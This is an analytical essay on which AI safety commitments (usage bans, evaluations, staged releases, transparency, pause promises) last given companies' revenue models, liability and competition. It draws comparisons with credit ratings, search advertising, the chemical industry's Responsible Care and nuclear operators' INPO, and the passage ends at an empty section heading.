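# Which AI Safety Commitments Survive Because They Match the Revenue Model

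## How do AI companies earn money, and what have they promised?

Frontier AI companies build the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known in the United States are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, which makes Gemini; Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram; and xAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes the chatbot Grok. All five have made safety commitments, meaning public statements that they will or will not do something to reduce harm from their AI. Most of these commitments began as voluntary promises, and a company that finds one expensive can often rewrite it. One possible explanation for why only some have lasted is each company's revenue model, meaning who pays it, for what, and on what terms.

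OpenAI and Anthropic both promise business customers that, by default, they will not train models on those customers' data. A bank or a law firm is unlikely to sign up without that promise, so keeping it brings in money. Both companies' terms also include usage bans, which forbid certain kinds of use, and enforcing a ban can mean turning away a paying customer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports that customers whom Anthropic had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms brought in 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of $33.2 billion. Some of that revenue may not involve safety violations, since commercial terms also cover matters such as reselling access. Anthropic did not predict that it would lose the whole sum, but it warned investors that stricter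 enforcement might slow its growth.

The promise about data protects customers, who can cancel their contracts if the company breaks it. A usage ban mostly protects third parties, who have no contract to cancel. Economists would call the promise about data incentive-compatible, meaning that the company is better off keeping it than breaking it, given how it earns money. Whether a usage ban is incentive-compatible depends on who the customers are.

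### Where the money comes from

The simplest source of income is the subscription, a flat monthly fee for a better chatbot than the free one. *曝OpenAI三季度收入突破670亿* (孙, 2026) reported, based on accounts of an investor call, that OpenAI had close to 100 million paying users in the third quarter of 2026. More than nine in ten of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users pay nothing.

Developers mostly buy metered access to a model, which they connect to their own software. They pay by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long, so the AI company's income rises with every use, including harmful ones. Anthropic earns most of its revenue this way. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that about $13.1 billion of the company's $16.3 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026 came from enterprise customers who pay by consumption. Those figures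 come from Anthropic's S-1, the prospectus a company files in the United States before it sells shares to the public. The pattern was similar in 2025, when usage fees brought in about $3.8 billion and subscriptions $789 million, according to 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌* (2026).

Under an enterprise contract, a large organisation negotiates its own terms for either kind of access. These might include a discount, security guarantees, or zero data retention, under which the AI company keeps no copy of the customer's prompts and outputs. Big buyers have bargaining power. Many of Anthropic's contracts let customers cut their usage or leave with little or no notice, as Kahn pointed out, and the company has been trying to move them onto multi-year deals with minimum spending in return for cheaper tokens. At the end of September, Anthropic counted about 250 customers worth more than $10 million a year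 each, and more than 11,900 worth at least $100,000, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. In 2025, two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of its revenue, as 龙 reported from a confidential draft of the prospectus in *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*. Each paid more than $500 million, and a company would think hard before imposing a rule that either of them disliked.

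AI companies also sell through the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which offer the models to their own customers and take a cut. Amazon and Google handled 47% of Anthropic's 2025 sales, up from 11% in 2023, and reportedly kept about 16 cents of each dollar. Both companies also invest in Anthropic, rent it computers and compete with it, and Anthropic has warned of possible conflicts of interest.

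In an advertising business, the paying customers are advertisers, who pay to reach users. Google and Meta built their businesses this way. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in 2026, and by the end of August they were bringing in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion, according to 孙. That is around 2% of OpenAI's total revenue.

Government contracts have been small by comparison. In mid-2025 the US Defense Department signed agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each, which is a little over 1% of what Anthropic now takes in over three months. (A government can also regulate a company, so its influence may well exceed its spending.)

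Finally, a company can give a model away and earn money elsewhere. From 2023 Meta published the weights of its Llama models, which are the numbers that training produces. Anyone with enough hardware can use them to run the models. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in 2024 that selling access to models was not Meta's business. Such a company loses few sales by releasing weights, but it also has little control over what people do with the model, so a usage ban is much harder to enforce.

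The table gives each company's latest revenue mix. The Google and Meta rows cover the whole corporation, including its non-AI businesses. Alphabet, Google's parent, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, and Meta had about $200 billion. xAI, which Musk merged into his rocket company SpaceX in February 2026, now goes by SpaceXAI. Its row lists sources of income without shares.

| Company | Who pays | Period | Source |
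|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Businesses about half, consumers about half; advertising around 2% of the total | Third quarter of 2026 (advertising: end of August) | 孙 |
| Anthropic | Enterprise customers paying by use, about 80%; the rest mainly subscriptions | First half of 2026 | Kahn |
| Google | Advertisers, nearly three-quarters; cloud customers, about 15%; the rest mainly subscriptions, apps and devices | 2025 | Alphabet's annual results |
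| Meta | Advertisers, about 98% | 2025 | Meta's annual results |
| xAI | Advertisers and subscribers on the social network X, Grok subscribers, developers, the US government, and Anthropic, which rents its computers | 2025–2026 | Kahn, for the computer rental |

The OpenAI row would have looked different three months earlier. The company's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that enterprise revenue doubled from the second quarter to the third while consumer revenue rose 20%. Since total revenue rose from $6.7 billion to $10 billion, those growth rates imply that businesses supplied only a little over a third of revenue in the second quarter. A revenue model can shift quite far in a few months, so a promise that suited a company in April may suit it less (or more) by October.

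The two companies' totals aren't directly comparable because they count some sales differently. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud provider, Anthropic can book the full $100 as revenue and list the provider's cut as an expense, while OpenAI books only its own share of certain partner sales, according to Mills's *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (2026). Both methods comply with US accounting rules. In September, OpenAI's annualized revenue, meaning recent sales projected over twelve months, was $50 billion by its own method and about $70 billion by a method similar to Anthropic's. If the same ratio held for the whole third quarter, OpenAI's $10 billion in revenue would become roughly $14 billion, much closer to Anthropic's $17 billion. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reported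 that OpenAI's annualized revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below its own projections.

### When investors pay the bills

This matters more because customers don't cover all the costs. At OpenAI they cover about half. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter, which means it spent roughly $21 billion. Investors fill the gap. In November, OpenAI was completing a funding round that valued it at $1.25 trillion and had already taken in a first $11 billion, about equal to its third-quarter loss, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

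A company in this position pays its staff and rents its computers with investors' money rather than revenue, so it may have to answer to its funders before its customers. A promise may be in trouble if investors think it will hold back growth, even if customers love it. Promises that annoy some buyers can survive if investors like them or don't notice them.

Anthropic comes much closer to covering its costs from sales. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company had an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter and $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Mowshowitz (2026) calculated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it had raised $141 billion in total and still had $131 billion of that in October. On those figures, Anthropic could lose every customer it has flagged for breaking its rules with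 little effect on its finances.

But Anthropic's amended prospectus of November 2026 disclosed about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Rijo described the spending as spread over the next two decades. The total equals about thirteen years of revenue at the third-quarter pace. Anthropic must pay for much of the cloud computing even if customers make little use of its models. "We must grow our customer base and expand revenue rapidly," the company told investors, in a passage quoted by Kahn. Competition is making this harder. By Nolan's account, price cuts and discounts took around $600 million off Anthropic's revenue between the second and third quarters. A company with cash in the bank has more room to refuse a sale, though spending commitments this large give it a reason to accept.

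Investors can have this kind of influence without holding votes. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a share structure in which a company belonging to the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to stockholders generally. The shares that go mainly to strategic business partners normally carry no vote, but a partner that also supplies the computers can influence the company in other ways. At Google and Meta, the advertising business has the investor's role because its profits pay for the AI research.

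### What the companies have promised

The promises come in five main kinds, and each costs a company something different.

Usage bans cost AI companies the customers who want the banned uses. Anthropic forbids anyone to use Claude to design biological weapons, but few honest buyers want to do that, so the ban costs it little revenue. A ban on military or police work could cost it more.

Evaluations, which test models for dangerous abilities, take staff, computing power and time before a launch. OpenAI promised in its Preparedness Framework of December 2023 to test its most advanced models for skills such as hacking and helping with biological weapons. The Preparedness Framework is a safety framework, which is a company's published policy on catastrophic risk. These policies usually set capability thresholds, the levels of dangerous ability at which the company must add stronger safeguards.

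In a staged release, a company first offers a model to a few users or in a limited form, then makes it generally available later. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, an early text generator that it feared people would use to mass-produce fake news. It published a small version in February and the full model in November. OpenAI had no commercial product at the time, so the nine-month delay cost it no sales. A company with paying customers would give up income during the wait unless it could charge the first few users more.

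Transparency means publishing what a company knows about its own models. Google promised in 2023 to report publicly on the abilities and limits of each significant new model. Companies usually do this in a system card (also called a model card), which is published with the model and describes its abilities, tests and safeguards. A system card costs little to produce, but it can give useful information to competitors, critics and people considering a lawsuit.

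A promise to stop training models appears to be the most expensive kind of commitment. In the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up with their abilities. This was an if-then commitment, a promise to take a stated measure if a test shows that a model has crossed a threshold. Such a commitment costs the company nothing until a model crosses the threshold, but it might then cost a great deal.

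Governments have gathered several of these promises into joint lists. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed with the White House to test models internally and externally before release, protect unreleased model weights, develop ways of marking AI-made audio and images, and report publicly on what their models can and cannot do. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks stating which risks they would treat as intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. Neither list set penalties for breaking the promises, and companies' records on the first have been uneven.

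### Held, redesigned, weakened or dropped

Suppose a company promises that outside experts will spend four weeks testing every new model before release. If the experts still get four weeks two years later, the commitment has **held**, meaning the company has kept it as written. If better tools let them run the same checks in one week, the company has **redesigned** the commitment, keeping it in a form that costs less. If they now test only the flagship models, or get three days and half the access, the company has **weakened** it by reducing its force or scope. If the company releases models without outside testing, it has **dropped** the commitment, even if the promise is still on its website.

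It is hard to tell whether a commitment has been redesigned or weakened, because a company that cuts back a promise has every reason to call the change an improvement. A fair test is whether the people the promise protects are as safe as they were before. If a company switches to cheaper, more modern testing that misses more dangers, it has weakened its commitment.

The word "held" also needs care. A usage ban can stay in a company's terms word for word while customers who break it keep paying, and the 5% to 7% that Anthropic reported suggests that enforcement can fall short of the rule. A promise to stop may also have held only because no model has yet reached the threshold, which tells us very little about what the company would do if one did.

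## When does keeping a safety promise pay?

Whether a safety promise is incentive-compatible depends on two sums of money: what the company would lose by breaking it, and what it gives up by keeping it. A company that cares only about profit keeps its promise when

**customer trust preserved + liability avoided + penalties avoided > sales forgone + ground lost to rivals**

Customer trust preserved is the business the company would lose if customers learned that it had broken its promise. Liability is the compensation it would owe to people it harmed, and penalties include fines and cancelled government contracts. The costs of keeping the promise include sales forgone, which are the customers the company turns away, and the work itself, such as testers' pay. They also include ground lost to rivals, which is whatever else a competitor gains by making the sale or launching first. Most of these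 amounts are uncertain, so the company has to multiply each one by its probability.

Economists have long studied the trust term. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked why a firm would deliver the quality it promised if no court would enforce the deal and its managers didn't value honesty for its own sake. They answered that a firm that cheats makes one unusually large profit and then loses its customers, so it stays honest as long as its future profits are worth more than the one-time gain. At an interest rate of 5%, their formula implies that cheating pays only if it brings in more than 21 times the profit of an ordinary honest period. At 25%, a rate that might suit a company unsure of surviving the next few years, the figure drops to five times.

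The threat of losing future profits only keeps a firm honest if customers find out about the cheating, and Klein and Leffler assumed that all of them do, immediately. The firm also has to earn more than a competitive return on honest sales, because otherwise it has no future profits to protect. They found that under perfect competition, firms always cheat on qualities that buyers can't check in advance. A long price war between AI companies could therefore weaken their safety promises even if customers cared as much about safety as before.

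### A worked example

Imagine a company with $10 billion in annual revenue that forbids customers to use its model for surveillance. The ban costs it $200 million in lost sales, or 2% of revenue. If the company dropped the ban, there would be a 10% chance that other customers would leave in protest and take $3 billion of business with them, an expected loss of $300 million. The company keeps the ban because it expects to come out $100 million ahead. The other rows of the table show how easily this result can change.

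| Situation | Cost of keeping the ban | Expected cost of breaking it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banned buyers would bring in 2% of revenue | $200 million | $300 million | Keep |
| The same, but a rival uses those sales to win another $150 million of the company's business | $350 million | $300 million | Drop |
| No such rival, but banned buyers would bring in 5% of revenue | $500 million | $300 million | Drop |
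| Banned buyers would bring in 5%, and a new law adds an expected penalty of $250 million | $500 million | $550 million | Keep |

An expected penalty of $250 million could mean a 25% chance of a $1 billion fine or a 5% chance of a $5 billion one. The company could drop the ban and later restore it without anyone there changing their mind about surveillance. The 5% figure is plausible, given how much of Anthropic's revenue came from customers it had flagged.

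A real company would compare profits instead of revenue, because serving the banned customers costs money too. It would also have to estimate the probabilities, and the 10% in this example is the least certain number. At 17%, the company would keep even the more expensive ban without legal pressure. Two executives with the same accounts could disagree about what to do, and when the sale is large, it's tempting to underestimate the risk of angering customers.

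### When customers bear the harm

An AI company can profit from safety even if nobody would sue it or blame it for an accident. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, built a mathematical model of how this works when one AI provider sells to several competing businesses. Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot to deal with customers. If the chatbot produces bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers and the provider's doesn't. The events in the model happen in this order:

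1. The provider decides how much to spend on safety training, for example on data that makes the model less likely to offer unqualified advice.
2. Each business bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each business decides how much further safety training to do itself.
4. The businesses compete for consumers.

Everyone in the model anticipates the later steps, so Tsoy solves it from the last step to the first. A business's cost per unit of output is *a* + *b*/*N*^β, where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* measures how expensive accidents are, *N* is the effective amount of safety training, and β determines how quickly accidents decline as training increases. *N* equals *k* + *n*^ρ, where *k* is the business's own training and *n* is the provider's. ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data is less useful to a travel agency than the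 agency's own.

Each business adds training until another piece of data would cost more than it saves. If the provider does more of the training, the business does less, but the total never falls. A safer model also leaves the business with more profit, so it can afford a higher fee. The fee they negotiate covers the provider's running costs plus a share of what the business gains from using the model. In the basic version, that share is the provider's only reward for safety.

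The provider may spend too little because it gets only a share of the gain. Suppose the two sides split the gain evenly, each business pays a fixed fee on top of running costs, and ρ is one half. Tsoy's formulas then imply that the provider does about a quarter of the training that would maximise everyone's combined profits, as long as the businesses would do some training of their own either way. The businesses make up the difference, but this costs more because each repeats work the provider could have done once for all of them. As a group, they would pay the provider to do more, but they bargain separately, so this doesn't happen.

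The provider's revenue model affects the size of this gap. One round of safety training benefits every customer, so it pays better when there are more of them. The provider also invests more if customers pay a fixed fee plus running costs than if it adds a profit margin to every token, because that margin makes the customer's own product more expensive to supply and so reduces the gain. By this reasoning, Anthropic has a somewhat weaker incentive to invest than a company selling the same service for a fixed fee, because its sales are mostly metered.

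Tsoy also finds that competition between providers lowers their fees but leaves safety training unchanged, provided that customers find it hard to switch. Moving existing liability from the businesses to the provider also has little effect on training, because the provider charges more. New liability increases training if training can prevent most accidents. If it can't, the extra cost makes the trade less profitable and may reduce investment in safety.

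These results are theoretical and apply better to promises about testing and training than to usage bans. In Tsoy's model, safety training never makes the product less useful, so the provider never loses a sale because of it. A usage ban can mean lost sales every day.

Tsoy's model also excludes catastrophic risk. It covers only smaller errors that become predictably rarer as training data grows. A travel agency has a good reason to pay for a chatbot that avoids bad legal advice, but much less reason to pay extra for one that can't help a stranger build a biological weapon.

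### When outsiders bear the harm

External harm, meaning harm to people who are neither the company nor its customers, seems to do little damage to trust. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied companies that British regulators had punished between 2001 and 2011. The regulators then normally announced a case only after closing it and setting the fine, so investors learned everything at once. The researchers removed cases with leaks or other confusing news, which left 40.

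In 26 of these cases the company had wronged its own customers or investors, for example by selling people unsuitable financial products. Its shares fell by an average of 2.62% over three days, after adjusting for the wider market. The other 14 cases involved harm to outsiders, through failures such as weak checks against money laundering. Shares in those companies rose by 0.24%, which is not statistically significant. Over the full sample, the loss of reputation was nearly nine times the fines, so investors can punish companies severely.

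Fourteen cases is a small sample, and a share price reflects only what investors expect customers to do. But research on pollution supports the same conclusion. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that broke environmental laws lost about as much market value as their legal penalties cost them, which leaves little of the loss to be explained by reputation. *Reputational penalties for environmental violations* (Brady, Evans and Wehrly, 2019) confirmed those findings and found no significant loss of reputation in newer data either. By contrast, *Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) found that when companies had deceived investors with false accounts, the loss of reputation was more than 7.5 times the legal penalty.

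AI customers may care more about harm to outsiders than a bank's customers do. If they don't, most of the pressure on AI companies to protect outsiders will have to come from liability and penalties. Armour and colleagues drew the same lesson for finance in a VoxEU column, arguing that regulators should set much higher penalties when the victims are outsiders.

Liability is limited, though, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if it can't pay what a court might order. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of someone with $30,000 who might cause an accident that does $100,000 of damage. That person has no more reason to prevent it than to prevent a $30,000 accident, since either would take everything they have.

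The gap becomes very large when the possible harm is catastrophic. If an AI model has a 0.1% chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, the expected cost to society is $10 billion. But a company worth $1 trillion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is only $1 billion. If the company could eliminate the risk by spending $3 billion, society would be $7 billion better off, but the company would be $2 billion worse off, and a promise to take the precaution would fail the test. Even $1 billion is a high estimate of the company's expected loss, because the courts might not hold it responsible or take everything it had.

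Shavell distinguished between taking too little care and taking up an activity that is too dangerous. An electricity company with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, then also spend too little on running it safely. For an AI company, the equivalent of building the plant would be releasing a model it should have withheld. In Shavell's model, a firm takes more care as its assets grow, and a firm with very little to lose takes none. This is worrying because an AI company that falls behind and runs short of cash might decide to gamble.

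How much a company saves by reducing risk depends partly on the legal rule. Under strict liability, a company pays for any harm it causes, so halving the risk in the example would save it $500 million. Under a negligence rule, a company that has taken proper care owes nothing. If halving the risk counted as proper care, the company would save the whole $1 billion and would be willing to spend up to that much. That is a stronger incentive, but it is still less than the $5 billion society would gain from the same precaution.

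Compulsory insurance would make a company pay for expected harm through its premiums, but it weakens the incentive to be careful if insurers can't see what the company is doing. It's also hard to imagine who would write a $10 trillion policy. Governments could require companies to hold minimum assets, although Shavell warned in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005) that this might wrongly shut out some firms with little money. They could also regulate safety directly, or threaten executives with prison if fines aren't enough to deter them.

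Executives would have to live through a catastrophe like everyone else, and that prospect may well influence them more than the threat of a lawsuit. But that motive is personal and doesn't appear in the company's accounts.

### Which promises should last?

If this reasoning is right, a promise should last when the buyer can see its benefit and would be harmed if it were broken. It should fail when the harm would fall on third parties and a rival can take the sale. Many promises fall between these two cases.

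| Situation | Example | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer bears the harm and can check | A contract not to train on a business customer's data, with audits | Held |
| The buyer bears the harm but can't check | Thorough testing for rare errors | Weakened quietly |
| The harm is external, but few buyers want the banned use | A ban on designing biological weapons | Held, at little cost |
| The harm is external and a rival can take the sale | A ban on lucrative surveillance work | Weakened or dropped |
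| The harm is external, but the law punishes every company that causes it | Safety tests required by law | Held while the expected penalty exceeds the gain from breaking the rule |

A company under pressure should usually try to redesign a safety promise before dropping it, because a cheaper version keeps most of the customers' trust. This should happen most often with testing, where better tools can lower the cost. A ban on a particular kind of customer is harder to redesign.

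If revenue explains which promises last, we would expect a company to start changing a promise after its revenue model changes, or when it can see the change coming. Bond ratings offer a real test because investors used to pay for them, and now the companies issuing the bonds do.

Promises to stop training or hold back a dangerous model are likely to be the most fragile. A model dangerous enough to trigger such a promise may also be very valuable to customers, and a rival may be only months behind. The company would then face its largest loss of sales just when it was supposed to keep the promise.

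### If a promise pays, does it change anything?

A sceptic could argue, with some truth, that a profitable promise is useless because the company would have done the same thing anyway. A company's ban on designing biological weapons, for instance, is weak evidence of how it would treat a dangerous use that sold well.

A safety promise can help make good behaviour profitable. Business customers can't watch an AI company handle their data, so a written commitment not to train on it brings in sales, which the company could lose by breaking the commitment. If the commitment is in a contract, customers can still enforce it if a future manager has different priorities.

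It's harder to learn a company's intentions. An observer needs a costly signal, an action that a company without those intentions wouldn't pay for. Suppose two companies would each expect to lose $300 million by breaking a ban. The first cares only about profit, but the second's leaders would give up a further $400 million to prevent the harm. If the ban costs $200 million, both companies keep it and look identical. If it costs $500 million, only the second keeps it. At $900 million both drop it, even though the second company's leaders do care. So observers can tell the two apart only if the ban costs between $300 million and $700 million, and outsiders rarely know those limits.

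Klein and Leffler also argued that buyers can treat money a firm can't get back, such as advertising spending, as a good sign, because a firm that has invested heavily in its name has more to lose by cheating. This spending is evidence only of incentives, however, since the managers in their theory don't care about honesty at all. To show that it cares about safety for its own sake, a company would have to give up more than it expects to get back. Even then, a cynical company might accept one well-publicised loss to win trust it planned to exploit later, so several expensive refusals over a number of years are better evidence than one.

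### How to avoid a circular argument

This theory becomes impossible to refute if its defenders infer a company's incentive to keep a ban from whether the ban survived. They could plausibly say that an expensive ban survived because it earned goodwill, or that a ban disappeared because the goodwill wasn't worth enough.

The remedy is to judge the incentive before looking at what the company did. For each promise, that means recording who was paying the company at the time, who would suffer if it broke the promise and whether a rival was ready to make the sale. Armour and colleagues avoided the problem in a similar way by sorting their cases by who was harmed instead of how the share price moved. Any claim about customer trust should also rest on evidence from before the outcome, such as a contract term, a warning to investors or a named buyer who threatened to leave.

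Cases in which the revenue model changed but the promise didn't are especially useful, because we can predict the direction of change even if nobody can put a figure on each side of the inequality. But a new law or a new chief executive may have arrived in the same year, and companies sometimes misjudge their own interests, so one surprising case wouldn't settle much.

The theory that safety commitments survive because they match the revenue model would be in doubt if companies repeatedly kept expensive promises that protected only outsiders, even though breaking them carried no legal penalty and rivals were openly taking their business. It would also be in doubt if companies repeatedly abandoned cheap promises that their largest customers were checking.

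## What happened in other industries when the paying customer changed?

A bond rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay its debt. For decades, investors paid the rating agencies to tell them which bonds were safe. Moody's began charging the companies that issued the bonds in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) did the same in July 1974. Both agencies still offered an independent opinion, but the paying customer now had a reason to want a high rating.

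Moody's began charging issuers four years before S&P did, which created something close to an experiment. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P started charging them too, its ratings rose to match Moody's. A stronger economy can't explain this, because it should have raised Moody's ratings of the same bonds too.

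The average rise was about 20% of a rating category, equivalent to one bond in five moving up a full category. The higher ratings lowered the interest rate on the bonds by about a tenth of a percentage point, a saving Jiang and colleagues valued at $51,000 a year in 1974, or over $222,000 in 2010 money. S&P raised its ratings only where it had more reason to please the issuer, on bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees and on bonds of lower credit quality.

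Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, though. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to agencies paid by investors. This may be because companies share more information with an agency they have hired. S&P's earlier ratings may also have been too low. Both findings could be true if the agencies learned more about every company and also gave the best-paying ones the benefit of the doubt. The change of payer clearly affected the ratings, but it is harder to say whether it made them less honest.

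Later evidence looks worse for the agencies. According to a research summary in the Review of Finance, they gave the most optimistic ratings to whichever type of debt was earning them the most. In 2005 they earned 2.5 times as much from structured finance, which includes bonds made from bundled mortgages, as from corporate bonds, but by 2009 corporate bonds were earning them more.

Charging investors again might not solve the problem. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Regulators make some investors hold more capital against low-rated bonds, so investors who want high yields without the extra capital want generous ratings. Paying customers give a company a reason to keep a promise only if they want it kept. AI companies may have the same problem with business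 customers who find safety checks inconvenient.

### Search engines and advertisers

Google's founders expected advertising to do to search engines roughly what issuers' fees may have done to ratings. As graduate students at Stanford, Brin and Page (1998) predicted in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* that search engines funded by advertising would favour advertisers over users. Their prototype's top result for "cellular phone" was a study of the dangers of using one while driving, and they doubted that a search engine could justify that result to phone companies that bought its advertisements. They had also noticed that a major search engine did not return a large airline's homepage for searches of the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive advertisement linked to that search.

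Brin and Page thought a search engine would lose business only if its bias were obvious. A search engine called OpenText had reportedly sold places at the top of its results, and it lost its business after an uproar. But hardly anyone could tell if a search engine moved friendly companies up a little and competitors down. Klein and Leffler's theory leads to the same worry about hidden cheating. Brin and Page concluded that the world needed a transparent search engine run by academics.

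Google's founders began selling search advertisements in 2000, labelling them and keeping them apart from the ordinary results. In a 2004 letter to prospective shareholders, they promised that the ordinary results were unbiased and that Google accepted no payment for them. The promise about payment has broadly held. Advertisers still can't buy a place among the ordinary results, although advertisements now take up much more of the page.

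The part about bias is more disputed. Even regulators with access to internal documents disagreed about what counted as bias. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for promoting its own shopping service, where merchants pay to appear, and demoting rival services in its search results. The EU's highest court upheld the decision in 2024. The US Federal Trade Commission had closed a case on similar complaints in 2013, after concluding that Google could plausibly defend its changes to search results as improvements for users.

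The Google case is weaker evidence than the bond ratings. Nobody can compare Google's search results with those of an identical company that never sold advertisements, and a dominant search engine might favour its own services under any revenue model.

### The chemical industry's promise to its neighbours

The chemical industry's paying customers stayed the same, and the pressure came from everyone else. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 its main US trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Members promised to follow more than 100 management practices covering pollution, accidents and worker safety.

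The promise was mostly about procedures. The pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without stating how much, and a company could satisfy it by using less paper in its offices. Each company assessed its own progress, and no outsider had to check. When King and Lenox evaluated the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the association had not expelled any company for falling short.

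King and Lenox used reports that US factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency on their releases of toxic chemicals. The data covered 3,606 facilities from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was, then estimated how much pollution to expect from a plant of a given size in a given part of the industry. They could then test whether members were cleaner than similar non-members and whether they were improving faster.

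Companies that joined the programme were dirtier to begin with, and they improved more slowly. The slower improvement is less certain, because it was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for fixed differences between companies. Members may also have reported their pollution more carefully, which would make them look worse at the start. At a minimum, the study found no sign that joining made a company clean up faster. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, but the acceleration after 1990 came almost entirely from companies outside the programme.

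King and Lenox suggested that a company with a poor record could use membership to look like everyone else and face less pressure to improve. That fits the inequality for when a promise pays, because members received the reputational benefit whether or not they did the work. The people living near a chemical plant are also rarely its customers.

Not everyone reads the programme's history this way. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which investigated the 2010 spill for the US government, cited research that attributed Responsible Care's success to executives who pressured laggards at industry meetings. The programme also became stricter. Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) quoted an industry representative who said that a new management system had replaced the old codes and that a compulsory security programme now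 included outside verification. King wrote in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox had helped the programme improve. If so, public data on pollution helped improve the programme when paying customers had not.

### Nuclear operators as hostages of each other

US nuclear operators made a similar promise, with much better results. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, they set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. Their customers were households and businesses, which paid electricity rates set by regulators and mostly couldn't choose another supplier. The operators worried about losing the whole industry, because the country could make its electricity in other ways. The head of Detroit Edison told his fellow chief executives in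 a speech, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee" (quoted in Taylor and Wolak, 2012, *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*). Rees took the title of his history of the institute, *Hostages of Each Other*, from that line.

In 2011, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling described how INPO's inspections worked. About 20 people, a third of them borrowed from other operators for that visit, examined each site every two years. Each inspection took five or six weeks and ended in a grade from 1, the best, to 5. Once a year INPO's president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and showed them everyone's grades, a practice one executive called "management by embarrassment". An executive whose plant had scored 4 had to explain why on the spot, and a 5 triggered a shutdown.

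INPO at first circulated its inspection reports throughout the industry, but this made chief executives nervous and the inspectors softened their language. It then began sending each report only to the plant's owner, and James Ellis, a later chief executive of INPO, said discussions became more candid. The public, whom the promise was meant to protect, couldn't see the grades.

The best-known test was Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant. INPO's inspectors found in December 1984 that its performance was declining, and gave it the lowest grade a year later. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal safety regulator, ordered the plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, wrote to a member of the company's board, calling the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He asked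 for copies to go to the plant's insurer, its co-owners and the regulator. Austin, a senior executive at Philadelphia Electric, sent the regulator its copy and accepted that management was responsible for the failures (Austin, 1988).

According to Taylor and Wolak, harsh criticism from a panel of industry executives led the board to push the top managers into early retirement, and their successors carried out INPO's reforms. Pate's chronology shows that more than two years of warnings before the shutdown had failed to fix the problem, though observers often cite the case as proof that the industry could discipline its own members. The regulator learned about the operators' behaviour from outside engineers working at the plant, who had first complained to management without success. Peer pressure seems to have worked much better once the government had closed the plant.

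Taylor and Wolak report that unplanned outages at nuclear plants became less frequent after Three Mile Island, especially at the plants that had been most prone to them, and that the country had no further major nuclear accident. It's hard to tell how much of this was due to INPO, because government supervision changed at the same time and every operator belonged to INPO, so there were no non-members for comparison, unlike in the chemical industry.

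### When reactors began selling at market prices

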